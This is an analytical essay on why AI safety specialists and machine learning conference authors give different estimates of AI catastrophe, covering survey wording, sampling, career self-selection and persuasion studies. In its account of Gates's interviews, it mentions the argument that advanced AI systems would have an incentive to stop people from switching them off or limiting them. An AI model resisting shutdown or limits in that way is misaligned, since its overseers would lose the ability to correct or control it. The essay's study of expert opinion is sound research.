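In Field's survey, which allows a direct comparison, safety researchers and academics differed by 1.7 points on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, by about 0.8 on whether technical researchers should be concerned about those risks, and by 0.15 on whether safety work tends to waste time. These figures are rough, and none of the statements was about laws or delaying development. Still, they fit the wider pattern that conference authors who doubt the specialists' warnings often support more safety work.

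Different risk estimates could lead groups to agree on research and testing but divide over a pause, even if they share the same values and agree on how well each policy would work. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe. Someone who puts that risk at 10% would expect the policy to lower it by one percentage point, while someone who puts it at 25% would expect a drop of two and a half points. Both will support the policy if its drawbacks are small, as with extra funding for research. They will disagree if the drawbacks are so large that only a drop of at least two points would justify them.

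Risk estimates explain only part of the disagreement about pace. In ESPAI's 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but only 34% preferred slower progress. Even if everyone who preferred slower progress belonged to that 51%, about a third of the group did not. They may doubt that a slowdown would make AI safer, or they may expect faster progress to bring benefits that outweigh the risk. A conference author who came to accept the specialists' risk estimate might therefore still reject a slowdown.

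## How wording and sampling change the answers

In ESPAI's 2023 round, changing the layout of one question moved the conference authors' date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by seventeen years. That is almost twice the gap between their most recent date, 2042, and the 2033 date that safety leaders gave for AGI in 2026. Rewording has usually moved researchers' risk estimates by only a few percentage points, although one change of format cut the public's estimates by a factor of several hundred thousand. The effect of sampling is harder to measure, because nobody knows how nonrespondents would have answered.

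### Two layouts, two definitions

Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed periods (10, 20 and 40 years). Grace and colleagues report that the 875 people who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while the 837 who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. In 2016 and 2022, asking for probabilities had also produced later dates.

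One person could easily give both answers. A researcher asked when HLMI will have a 50% chance of existing might say fifteen years from now. If asked instead for the probability of HLMI within ten, twenty and forty years, the same researcher might write 20%, 35% and 55%, because low numbers feel prudent for dates that close. A curve through those three points reaches 50% after about 35 years, though it isn't obvious that either answer is the researcher's real view.

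ESPAI's headline dates combine the two layouts, but the safety leaders were asked only for the year with a 50% chance, the layout that produces earlier dates. In 2023, that layout gave a date 17 years away, compared with 24 years for the combined figure. If the same ratio held in 2024, conference authors answering in this layout would have given about 2037, not 2042. The gap with the safety leaders would then be four years instead of nine, and the leaders' easier definition of AGI could explain those four years.

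Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the answers even more. In 2023, the date was 2047 for tasks (1,714 respondents) and 2116 for occupations (774 respondents). Question order may be part of the reason. Before dating the automation of every occupation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. The tasks question didn't follow a series like this. Only the tasks question included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

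Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked respondents how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human-level ability while they had worked in it, then projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because a researcher's own area may be far easier than the hardest human task.

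### Versions of the extinction question

In 2023, the three extinction questions and the one about "extremely bad" outcomes gave these results.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
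| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The four-point difference between the general version and the one about control could be due to chance. The six-point drop for the version with a deadline probably isn't, and it is in the expected direction, since adding a deadline can't make an outcome more likely. The drop is small, though, so most conference authors who see a serious risk seem to place it within the next century. The 2100 deadline in the safety leaders' question may therefore have lowered their answers less than the 2020 survey of specialists suggests.

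Wording had a bigger effect on the mean, which was 9% for the "extremely bad" question and 16.2% for the general extinction question. The "extremely bad" figure should be the higher one, because that outcome can include disasters short of extinction and respondents were told to assume that HLMI will exist. It was probably lower because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so anyone who wanted to give 15% to catastrophe had to take it from another outcome. A question that asks for a single probability doesn't make respondents weigh the alternatives in this way.

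Specialists have usually given a single probability, so ESPAI's extinction questions are a fairer comparison than its five-outcome question. The choice of question matters for the 2022 survey, where the median was 5% on the five-outcome question but already 10% on the extinction question about losing control of AI, though only 162 people answered the latter.

### Percentages and odds

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports a far larger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside a tournament it held in 2022. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

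In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and including death by lightning (1 in 300,000). Participants then gave their estimates by completing the phrase "1 in X". The median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million for extinction, a factor of 750,000, and from 2% to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, a factor of 600,000.

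The follow-up changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which of them mattered. The examples of rare events may have led people to think of tiny numbers. But people asked for a percentage also tend to give whole numbers between 1 and 99, and someone who thinks "possible but very unlikely" may write 2% without meaning one chance in fifty. The follow-up also doesn't show which format comes closer to what people believe, or whether most of them had a settled belief.

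AI researchers may be less easily swayed by wording, because they work with numbers and some have held a view on the question for years. AI Impacts adds that a respondent who thought the chance was one in a million, but felt obliged to enter a whole number, would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines also gave somewhat higher estimates than those who had thought little, even though they had presumably seen more examples of rare events.

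These are reasonable arguments against a 750,000-fold error, but a much smaller one would still matter. If the new format lowered conference authors' estimates from 5% to 0.1%, they would seem much less concerned. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents. Only an experiment on researchers that varied the examples and the answer format separately could settle the question.

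Even if asking for percentages rather than odds strongly inflates people's answers, that would not explain why specialists give higher numbers, because organisers have asked both groups for percentages. The format would have to inflate the specialists' answers more than the conference authors'. The opposite seems more likely, since people without a settled view are easier to sway and specialists have mostly settled theirs. Asking both groups for odds might then lower both figures but widen the gap in relative terms.

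### What researchers mention unprompted

ESPAI's respondents gave a probability in answer to a question that mentioned "extinction". In their University College London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked "What worries you most about AI?" without suggesting any dangers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes how the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of them (about 126), with similar proportions in academia and industry.

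Some related worries fall into neighbouring categories: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). With existential risk, they add up to 12%. The true share is probably a little lower, because the team filed some answers under more than one category (the percentages for all categories total about 137%). Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement. "Rogue AI taking over" is easy to classify, but a fear of losing control of AI could fit two or three categories.

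The 3.4% is compatible with almost any median risk estimate, including 5% or 10%. If 100 researchers all gave extinction a 10% chance but worried most about misinformation, the median would be 10%, but 0% would name extinction in the open question. If three of them were sure of extinction and the other 97 thought it impossible, 3% would name it and the median would be zero.

Open questions also produce lower figures for every other worry. In ESPAI's 2024 round, 83% of respondents thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 8.8% of the London answers mentioned misinformation. In ESPAI, 46% said the same of a powerful AI system with badly set goals, while existential risk and alignment together reached at most 7.4% in London. Each figure is six to ten times lower in the open format, but both surveys place misinformation above loss of control.

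The same thing happens when the question is about extinction. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked UK respondents to list, without any suggestions, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI and 10% would name natural disasters. The ranking of dangers closely matched that of a 2023 YouGov poll that used a different method.

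AI Impacts considers the London survey much weaker than its own. It criticises the 4% response rate and says the team chose whom to invite in a way that outsiders can't check and apparently discarded 20% of completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is defending a rival survey, but these are real weaknesses. They matter less here because the 3.4% doesn't contradict ESPAI's medians.

### Whether the questions presuppose the danger

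Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, which not every AI researcher believes. He argued that with this assumption, almost any result could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted researchers to assess each risk and benefit carefully instead of guessing how much to worry.

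He is right that the "extremely bad" question opens by assuming HLMI will exist. The three extinction questions do not, so someone who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer zero. Respondents can also write "never" when asked for its date. If the assumption inflated answers, the "extremely bad" question should have produced the highest numbers in the table, but it produced the lowest.

Dietterich's broader complaint, that a questionnaire that keeps returning to extinction may make it seem a more serious possibility than respondents had thought, is harder to test. Everyone who finished ESPAI saw it mentioned at least twice. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rule before they saw any mention of extinction. Comparing their answers with those of the other half, who saw extinction mentioned first, would partly test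 the complaint.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. The version about losing control partly specifies how, and its median was higher than the general version's, so vagueness alone doesn't seem to explain the high answers. But "inability to control" is still vague, and a more detailed scenario might have had a different effect.

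Katja Grace told the magazine that the public should know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. In the *FAQ* she adds that policy decisions already rest on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a decision-maker's advisers. This is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't make the answers accurate, and Grace treats them as rough estimates.

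Other critics point to the survey's funding. Some of it came from organisations that support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly focuses on AI risk. Grace replies that money for this kind of research has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please a particular funder. In 2022 she also tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including MIRI's, and all had response rates of 8% or 9% before reminders, though she admits that this was not a careful experiment.

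### Who answers ESPAI

Dietterich opened the questionnaire and left because of its contents. AI Impacts can count the people who left at that stage but can't tell why they did. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the questionnaire and 492 of them (15%) answered nothing. Even if all 492 would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, including them would have lowered the share of answers at 5% or above only from 58% to 49%, and the median to just under 5%. Few of them can have left because the questionnaire mentioned extinction, since the word appeared only on the third page and nobody could go further without answering something.

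Some people also dropped out partway, especially in earlier rounds. Grace reported that three quarters of those who agreed to take the 2016 survey reached the question about long-run outcomes. The proportion was similar in 2022 and rose to 97% in 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, too large a change to be chance. Less worried people may have been more likely to drop out in 2022. But that would explain the whole fall only if more than nine in ten of the dropouts would have answered less than 10%, so something else probably changed too.

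Most of the people AI Impacts invited never opened the questionnaire. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. To raise it, the team tested a $50 reward on a small group, found that it brought in substantially more replies than no reward, and then offered it to everyone. The team also sent at least four reminders. The payment should also reduce bias, since $50 appeals to researchers who don't care about the topic.

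To see who was missing, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not.

- People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but in 2023 industry and academia had the same median extinction estimate, 5%.
- Women were 66% as common. They expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of either group.
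- Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Of those who did, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same as the 58% for all respondents.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply. Respondents who had studied there as undergraduates gave a median extinction estimate of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe.

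Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face who ignored her invitation, suspected that busy senior people would be missing from the survey. The citation figures support this, but including the missing researchers would hardly have changed the result. The only hint of a difference comes from people with at least twenty years in their current field, 48% of whom put the risk at 5% or more. Mitchell also pointed out that AI Impacts leaves out the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers who publish there tend to focus on present harms, so including them would probably lower the risk estimates, though nobody has measured by how much.

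Demographic checks can't detect a difference in opinion between two researchers of the same age, sex and employer. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who didn't want to take part why. Only 12 replied, and two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as attention going to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. If that share were typical, many people would be declining because of their opinions, but 12 replies from tens of thousands of emails are too few to show that it is.

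People concerned about AI may be more likely to reply, which would push the risk estimates up. Even if the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in smarter-than-human machines were all safety specialists and gave the highest risk estimates, removing them would make the median roughly the current 45th percentile, which was still 5%.

The 2024 median of 10% is more sensitive to who responded. With the three versions pooled, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so removing just over 2% of the sample, all from that group, would push the median below 10%. A small excess of worried respondents could therefore account for the difference between a headline figure of 5% and one of 10%.

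Respondents who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought, a wider group, also gave higher answers, with a median extinction estimate of 9%. An appendix table in Grace and colleagues' paper implies a much larger gap, with 71% of this group giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about the subject. The medians are safer to use because those shares are hard to reconcile with the 38% for the whole sample. They would mean that almost none of the roughly 970 people in between gave such an outcome more than a 10% chance.

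The shortage of staff from the leading AI companies is a different problem, because people who don't publish at the six venues are never invited. The equal medians for industry and academia are weak evidence that these staff would answer like everyone else, because "industry" covers any company that employs researchers. The missing people probably expect faster progress, which would make ESPAI's dates too late. Their small numbers limit their effect on the risk median. If they made up 5% of the field and all of them gave at least 10%, the share of answers at or above 10% in 2024 would rise from 51% to about 53%, and the median would stay at 10%.

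### Who is invited to specialist surveys

If worried researchers are more willing to answer ESPAI, its results overstate how worried machine learning researchers are, and the real gap with specialists is larger than the published one. Sampling could explain the gap only if ESPAI underrepresented worried researchers or the specialist surveys overrepresented worried specialists.

Organisers have found specialists through colleagues, employers and guest lists, and people who know each other tend to share views. A survey drawn from one social circle can therefore be unrepresentative of specialists as a whole. This is separate from the effect of career choice, which influences who becomes a specialist.

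The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament shows how much recruitment can skew a sample. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Some of that difference could come from the experts' ties to effective altruism rather than their knowledge of their subjects.

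### How much of the gap this could explain

Wording could account for the whole difference in dates. ESPAI's date shifted by 17 years depending on the question's layout, and by 69 years depending on whether the question asked about tasks or occupations. The gap between ESPAI's date and the safety leaders' date is nine years under one ESPAI definition and 65 under the other. Specialists may still expect human-level AI sooner, but the existing dates aren't enough to show that.

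The size of the gap in risk estimates depends on which surveys are compared. The 2020 survey of specialists had a median of 10%, the same as the median for ESPAI's question about control in 2022 and 2023, so this comparison shows no gap. Bensinger's second question in 2021 had a median of 30%, 25 points above the median for ESPAI's general question. The gap between the 2026 meeting and ESPAI's 2024 round was 15 points, near the middle of this range.

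Grace and colleagues cite figures from the 2022 tournament, which asked AI experts and general existential-risk experts the same question about the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100. The AI experts gave a median of 3%, and the 15 general existential-risk experts gave 4.75%. Both figures are far below 10% and 25%, perhaps because the question covered only literal extinction. The difference between the two groups is under two points, and with so few people the true difference could be zero or several times larger. The AI experts were also a poor stand-in for conference authors, because many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism.

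Even the contrast at the low end is partly due to how the questions were laid out. The conference authors who gave an extremely bad outcome a 0% chance were dividing 100% among five outcomes, which makes it easy to leave the last one at zero, while the safety leaders were answering a single question about catastrophe.

Wording and sampling could plausibly account for much of the fifteen-point gap, but probably not all of it. In Field's survey, the few safety researchers and the academics read identical statements and still differed widely on whether people overstate catastrophic risks. The specialist medians of 10%, 20%, 25% and 30% also all equal or exceed ESPAI's highest median. If the differences came only from quirks of each questionnaire, some specialist medians should have been lower than ESPAI's. However, a bias shared by the surveys' methods of finding specialists could produce the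 same pattern, and no survey has yet drawn specialists at random from a list compiled by someone outside the organisers' networks.

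## Self-selection into safety work and into machine learning

Safety specialists could give much higher risk estimates than other researchers even if both groups had the same knowledge. Suppose 1,000 machine learning researchers have read the same papers but still disagree about the risk, with an average estimate of 8.2%. If the most worried are the most likely to move into safety work, the average estimate among those who move will be higher than 8.2%.

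| Risk estimate | Researchers | Share entering safety work | Safety specialists | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 0.5% | 3 | 597 |
| 10% | 300 | 2% | 6 | 294 |
| 40% | 100 | 15% | 15 | 85 |

The 24 specialists average about 28% and the other 976 researchers about 8%, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. The medians are further apart, at 40% and 2%. The 20-point gap between the means is wider than the 16-point gap between the mean at the 2026 safety meeting (34%) and the mean in ESPAI's 2024 round (18%). Most of the very worried researchers (85 of 100) do not enter safety work, so the many high estimates among conference authors are not evidence against self-selection.

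The size of the gap depends on how strongly worry affects the choice of career. In the table, the most worried researchers are thirty times as likely to enter safety work as the least worried. If the shares entering safety work were instead 1%, 2% and 4%, there would be 16 specialists with an average risk estimate of 14.5%, and the gap would be only about six points. Nobody seems to have measured the real shares. Measuring them would mean asking a large group of students for their risk estimates and checking years later which had gone into safety work.

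### How people come to work on safety

*Building the field of AI safety* estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025, so at least nine in ten specialists must have joined in those eight years. Safety work itself has had little time to change their views, which makes the views they arrived with more important.

The best evidence on how safety specialists came to the field is a survey that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran in autumn 2020. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the 217 respondents as mostly people involved or interested in longtermist work, which includes AI safety and other efforts to protect the long-term future. The median respondent was 20 when they first came across effective altruism or related ideas, such as Bostrom's work on existential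 risk, and 27% were 18 or younger. About 4% had come across these ideas in a class. Nearly all of those classes were in philosophy, and only one was in computer science.

Most of these people, then, encountered the ideas before any advanced technical training. That fits self-selection, but the age at which someone first heard about a danger doesn't show when they came to believe in it. Two students who first heard about it at 20 would both give that age, even if one was alarmed at once and the other was persuaded only after three years of sceptical reading.

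Respondents also listed what had most increased the good they expected to do. Open Philanthropy classed 45–50% of the 867 answers as clearly related to effective altruism and neighbouring communities. The rest included a supportive family and an altruistic temperament. The question did not mention AI, so the answers show how important these communities were to people's careers, but not whether the communities raised anyone's estimate of AI risk.

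Recruitment programmes also seem to matter a great deal. The funder Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in AI safety, and over 60% named a specific programme or similar project as one of the main influences on their choice of path, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, also concludes from the organisation's surveys that past recruitment had large and predictable effects.

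Coefficient Giving funds such projects, and people whose careers depended on one may give it too much credit. Even if the 60% is accurate, a fellowship could have this effect either by persuading doubters or by finding students who were already worried and giving them a job. Comparing accepted applicants with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place would help distinguish these explanations, especially if both groups gave risk estimates before and after the fellowship.

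People may also enter safety work because of their values and not because they think catastrophe is likely. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the field as heavily influenced by effective altruism, which treats reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations could devote a career to a 1% risk, while someone who cares mostly about people alive today might not do so for a 10% risk. The more values drive career choice, the less that choice can explain the gap in risk estimates, and it would explain none of the gap if people chose only on values that were unrelated to their estimates.

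### People who leave or change their minds

Self-selection continues after people enter a field, because those who stop believing in its purpose have a reason to leave. Rose acknowledges that Open Philanthropy's survey mainly covers success stories and provides very little information about people who started towards longtermist work and then turned away from it.

Surveys of effective altruists have the same problem. Rethink Priorities found that the average priority they gave AI risk had risen since 2015, but warned that this could reflect people joining and leaving rather than changing their views. A commenter on AE Studio's survey results presented other data in which the most engaged effective altruists gave AI risk a higher priority than the less engaged. Among people dissatisfied with the movement, 16% complained of too much focus on AI, existential risk or the long term. If such people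 leave, average concern about AI risk among effective altruists will rise even if nobody becomes more worried.

There is some evidence that specialists revise their views, since most of those surveyed in 2020 had become less inclined to expect a sudden takeover by a single AI system. But they had changed their minds about the kind of catastrophe to expect, and may have been just as worried overall. A resignation doesn't necessarily mean that someone has become less worried either. Jacob Coxon was still warning of human extinction when he left Anthropic in 2026.

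Some organisers have collected more useful data but not published it. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, one of them offered to privately share data on participants' attitudes to AI safety before and after a series of hackathons. The same person had surveyed 70 people about arguments for AI risk and summed up the question as "what converted you". A survey of converts can identify persuasive arguments, but not how many people heard them and weren't persuaded.

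### Researchers who have thought more about the subject

If knowledge raises risk estimates, conference authors who have thought hard about advanced AI should give higher ones. Their estimates were only a little higher in ESPAI's 2023 round, where the median extinction estimate was 9% among those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines and 5% among those who had thought little.

Grace and colleagues point out two possible explanations for the link between thinking more about AI risk and being more concerned about it. Thinking about a subject presumably improves people's predictions, but people may also think about it because they are already concerned. A researcher who put the risk at 20% after reading one news article would have good reason to keep reading, while one who put it at 0.1% would probably do something else. A year later, the first would report much more thought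 than the second even if neither had changed their estimate. The link Field found between familiarity with safety concepts and concern has the same two possible explanations.

Respondents' answers about good outcomes suggest that the researchers who think most about advanced AI may simply expect it to have larger effects. On ESPAI's five-outcome question, those who had thought more about the topic gave a median of 15% to an "extremely good" outcome, compared with 10% for those who had thought less. Both groups gave 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome. If worry were the only reason researchers took an interest in advanced AI, those who had thought more about it should not also have been more hopeful.

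However, the appendix table with the doubtful 71% figure for extremely bad outcomes suggests the opposite. In that table, only 41% of the more thoughtful group gave an extremely good outcome more than a 10% chance, which is impossible if the group's median was 15%. At least one of the tables must be wrong, so the group's apparent hopefulness is not reliable.

The difference on the extinction question doesn't depend on either table. Conference authors who had given the subject "a lot" of thought answered 9%, close to the specialists surveyed in 2020 (10%) but far below those at the 2026 meeting (25%). "A lot" of thought could mean a few evenings for someone who works on image recognition, so this is a poor measure of how years of safety work would affect their answer.

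### An audience that was worried before it arrived

Polls taken at a public lecture at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 show how high estimates can be among people who choose to attend an event about AI risk. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He and the moderator, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, polled the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both polls.

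Before Soares spoke, the median answer for extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. The mean was 50.5%, far above the 2023 ESPAI mean of 16.2%, although differences in wording and timing probably explain part of the gap.

Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In surveys that used identical wording, 70% of US voters agreed in 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted by 2026, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. Even so, the 53-point gap with students at the same university suggests that a lecture with this title attracted people who were already concerned.

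Attendees who had heard little about existential risk from AI gave about the same estimates before the lecture as those who had heard a great deal. This shows that people can be very worried without knowing the subject well, but knowledge and worry may still be linked in the wider population. A newcomer who attends a lecture on human extinction is probably worried already, whereas a well-read person may come to argue with the speaker.

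The session took about an hour and consisted of the talk, a moderated discussion that included counterarguments, and audience questions. Afterwards the mean had risen by six points, to 56.9%, and the median was in the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. The average rose by three points among the 32 who knew a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and the others did not change theirs.

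Arguments can evidently change newcomers' views, at least for an evening. But the audience started 34 points above ESPAI's mean, so who attended probably contributed more to the high final figure than the lecture did. The six-point shift may also overstate the lecture's effect, because some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. A career is a much bigger commitment than a lecture, so worry may have a stronger effect on who enters safety work, although salaries, skills and visas also limit that choice.

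### Optimists in machine learning

Conference authors also chose their careers, and people excited about AI have more reason to enter machine learning than people who think it will do more harm than good. If this affects who enters the field, ESPAI's figures understate the concern that equally well-informed people outside it would feel. Kestin and Soares note that career selection could bias AI researchers towards lower risk estimates.

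The effect on the average is probably limited. If the 100 most worried people in the invented example had avoided machine learning, the average of the remaining 900 would be 4.7% instead of 8.2%, a drop of less than four points. Attracting worried people, however, raised the specialists' average by almost twenty points. Most people in the example had low estimates, so removing the few high ones changes the average much less than gathering them in one small group does. The drop would be larger in a population with more worried people.

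AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* also argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter AI research, and that those who think human-level AI is close are more likely to work on AGI. In a collection of published predictions, the median predicted date for human-level AI was about two decades earlier among AGI researchers than among other AI researchers. The collection had only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000. AI Impacts also accepts that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation for the difference.

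"Optimistic" in that argument means expecting human-level AI soon, not expecting it to turn out well. Many safety specialists seem to be both optimistic in this sense and terrified. Self-selection could therefore make both groups' predicted dates too early, and probably the specialists' more so, since people who expect human-level AI to be a century away have little reason to spend a career preparing for it.

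Evidence that people who are optimistic about AI's benefits are more likely to enter machine learning is mostly indirect. In the 2025 Pew survey, AI experts were much more likely than the US public to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country. This could be because enthusiasts became AI researchers, but it could also be because researchers understood the benefits better or came to like what they worked on. A direct test would need to include people who could have entered the field but decided against it, and surveys of AI researchers don't reach them.

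### Careers and funding

Incentives could also change people's views, or what they are willing to say, after they have chosen a field. A machine learning researcher who concludes that the work may kill everyone must choose between continuing and giving up years of training. Researchers with longer careers have more to lose. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports that Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, talked to more than 100 academics about AI safety and found that the less experienced ones were more sympathetic.

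ESPAI offers some support for this. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 54% of those who had spent at least five years in their current field, 51% of those with at least ten years and 48% of those with at least twenty. The share also fell as citations rose, from 62% among researchers with at least 100 to 56% among those with at least 10,000, though 56% is still close to the figure for all respondents. The decline with experience could have other explanations. Researchers with long careers may have seen many confident predictions about AI fail, or the most worried of their generation may have left the field.

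Industry researchers and academics had the same median extinction estimate, even though financial incentives should affect views most clearly in industry, where salaries and shares often depend on AI's success. Industry researchers were only slightly more hopeful, giving an extremely good outcome a median probability of 12.75%, compared with 10% among academics. Academics also benefit from enthusiasm for AI, through grants and student numbers, so this comparison can't rule out that incentives affect both groups' views.

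Company leaders have a more obvious motive for bias. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes them as keen to raise money and selected for their high expectations of AI, but adds that they can see the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

The incentives in safety work favour people who are concerned about AI risk. A specialist who decided the risk was one in a million would find it hard to justify the job to a funder, or to friends who had made the same career choice. Some employers also look for commitment. *Building the field of AI safety* advises people considering jobs in recruiting and training specialists that "dedication to the cause is critical", because it helps them to inspire others. It also warns that the pay is lower than in technical roles and that the experience counts for relatively little outside AI safety. Those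 conditions put off people who don't believe in the cause and make it harder to leave for anyone who stops believing in it.

Nobody seems to have measured how much these pressures change specialists' risk estimates. Open Philanthropy's survey contains a hint that people's judgements favour their employers and funders. OpenAI staff tended to say that OpenAI had increased the good they expected to do. Open Philanthropy advised readers to mostly ignore its own high ranking, partly because it ran the survey and could see who gave each answer.

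## Tests of expertise in debates and forecasting records

If safety specialists are better informed than other researchers, sceptics who hear their arguments at length should move towards their views, and the specialists' forecasts should come true more often. Arguments have influenced some researchers, but two groups that debated AI risk for weeks ended almost as far apart as they began. AI experts predicted recent AI progress somewhat better than superforecasters did, though both groups underestimated it. These studies cover related groups, such as AI experts with ties to the safety field and newsletter readers who expect AGI soon, rather than directly comparing safety specialists with conference authors.

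### Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates talked to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, so the sample was close to the population that ESPAI surveys. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them.

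For each argument, 55 researchers, or nearly 60% of those who responded, said at some point that it was valid. But 58 called the argument about designers' intentions invalid at some point, so at least 18 called it both valid and invalid in the same conversation. Similarly, 9 of the 30 who said that AGI would never arrive also gave a rough date for it.

Gates emailed 86 of the researchers five to six months later, and 82 replied. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a lot for one conversation, especially since Field's short reading passages had no detectable effect. People may take an argument more seriously when they can raise objections and get answers.

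However, Gates didn't ask in which direction their beliefs had changed. Of the 47 respondents who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. Some of the others may have become more worried, and some surer that the argument was wrong. The new actions are also hard to interpret, because none of the 12 people who reported taking one had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. There was no comparison group, and some people may have been polite to an interviewer they had liked. To find out whether the arguments raise risk estimates, Gates would have needed each person's estimate before and after hearing them.

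In the interviews, researchers who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index, a measure of how often others cite someone's papers, and tended to work at higher-ranked universities. The correlation with university rank was about 0.37 among 67 people, which accounts for roughly 14% of the variation, and Gates did not correct for testing many such links. These results are some evidence against the idea that worry comes from a poor grasp of machine learning. But in ESPAI's 2023 round, the most-cited researchers were slightly less worried than the less-cited ones, so professional standing does not reliably predict how worried a researcher is.

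### Debates between worried experts and sceptics

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid people who disagreed about AI risk to try to persuade each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

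At the end of the tournament, the AI experts gave a median probability of 12% to a catastrophe by 2100 in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters gave 2.1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and about 0.4%. Karger and colleagues found that the two groups' forecasts barely converged during the tournament, and the groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk.

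The superforecasters had months to learn what the experts knew, but most did not change their views. This weakens the view that expertise explains the gap, and equally the view that skilled forecasters can talk experts out of their fears. The incentives may have been too weak for either group to persuade the other. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog essay about the results, points out that when probabilities are this low, a participant gains very little money or credibility by refining them. About half of the experts also dropped out, so many superforecasters may have debated with only a few of them.

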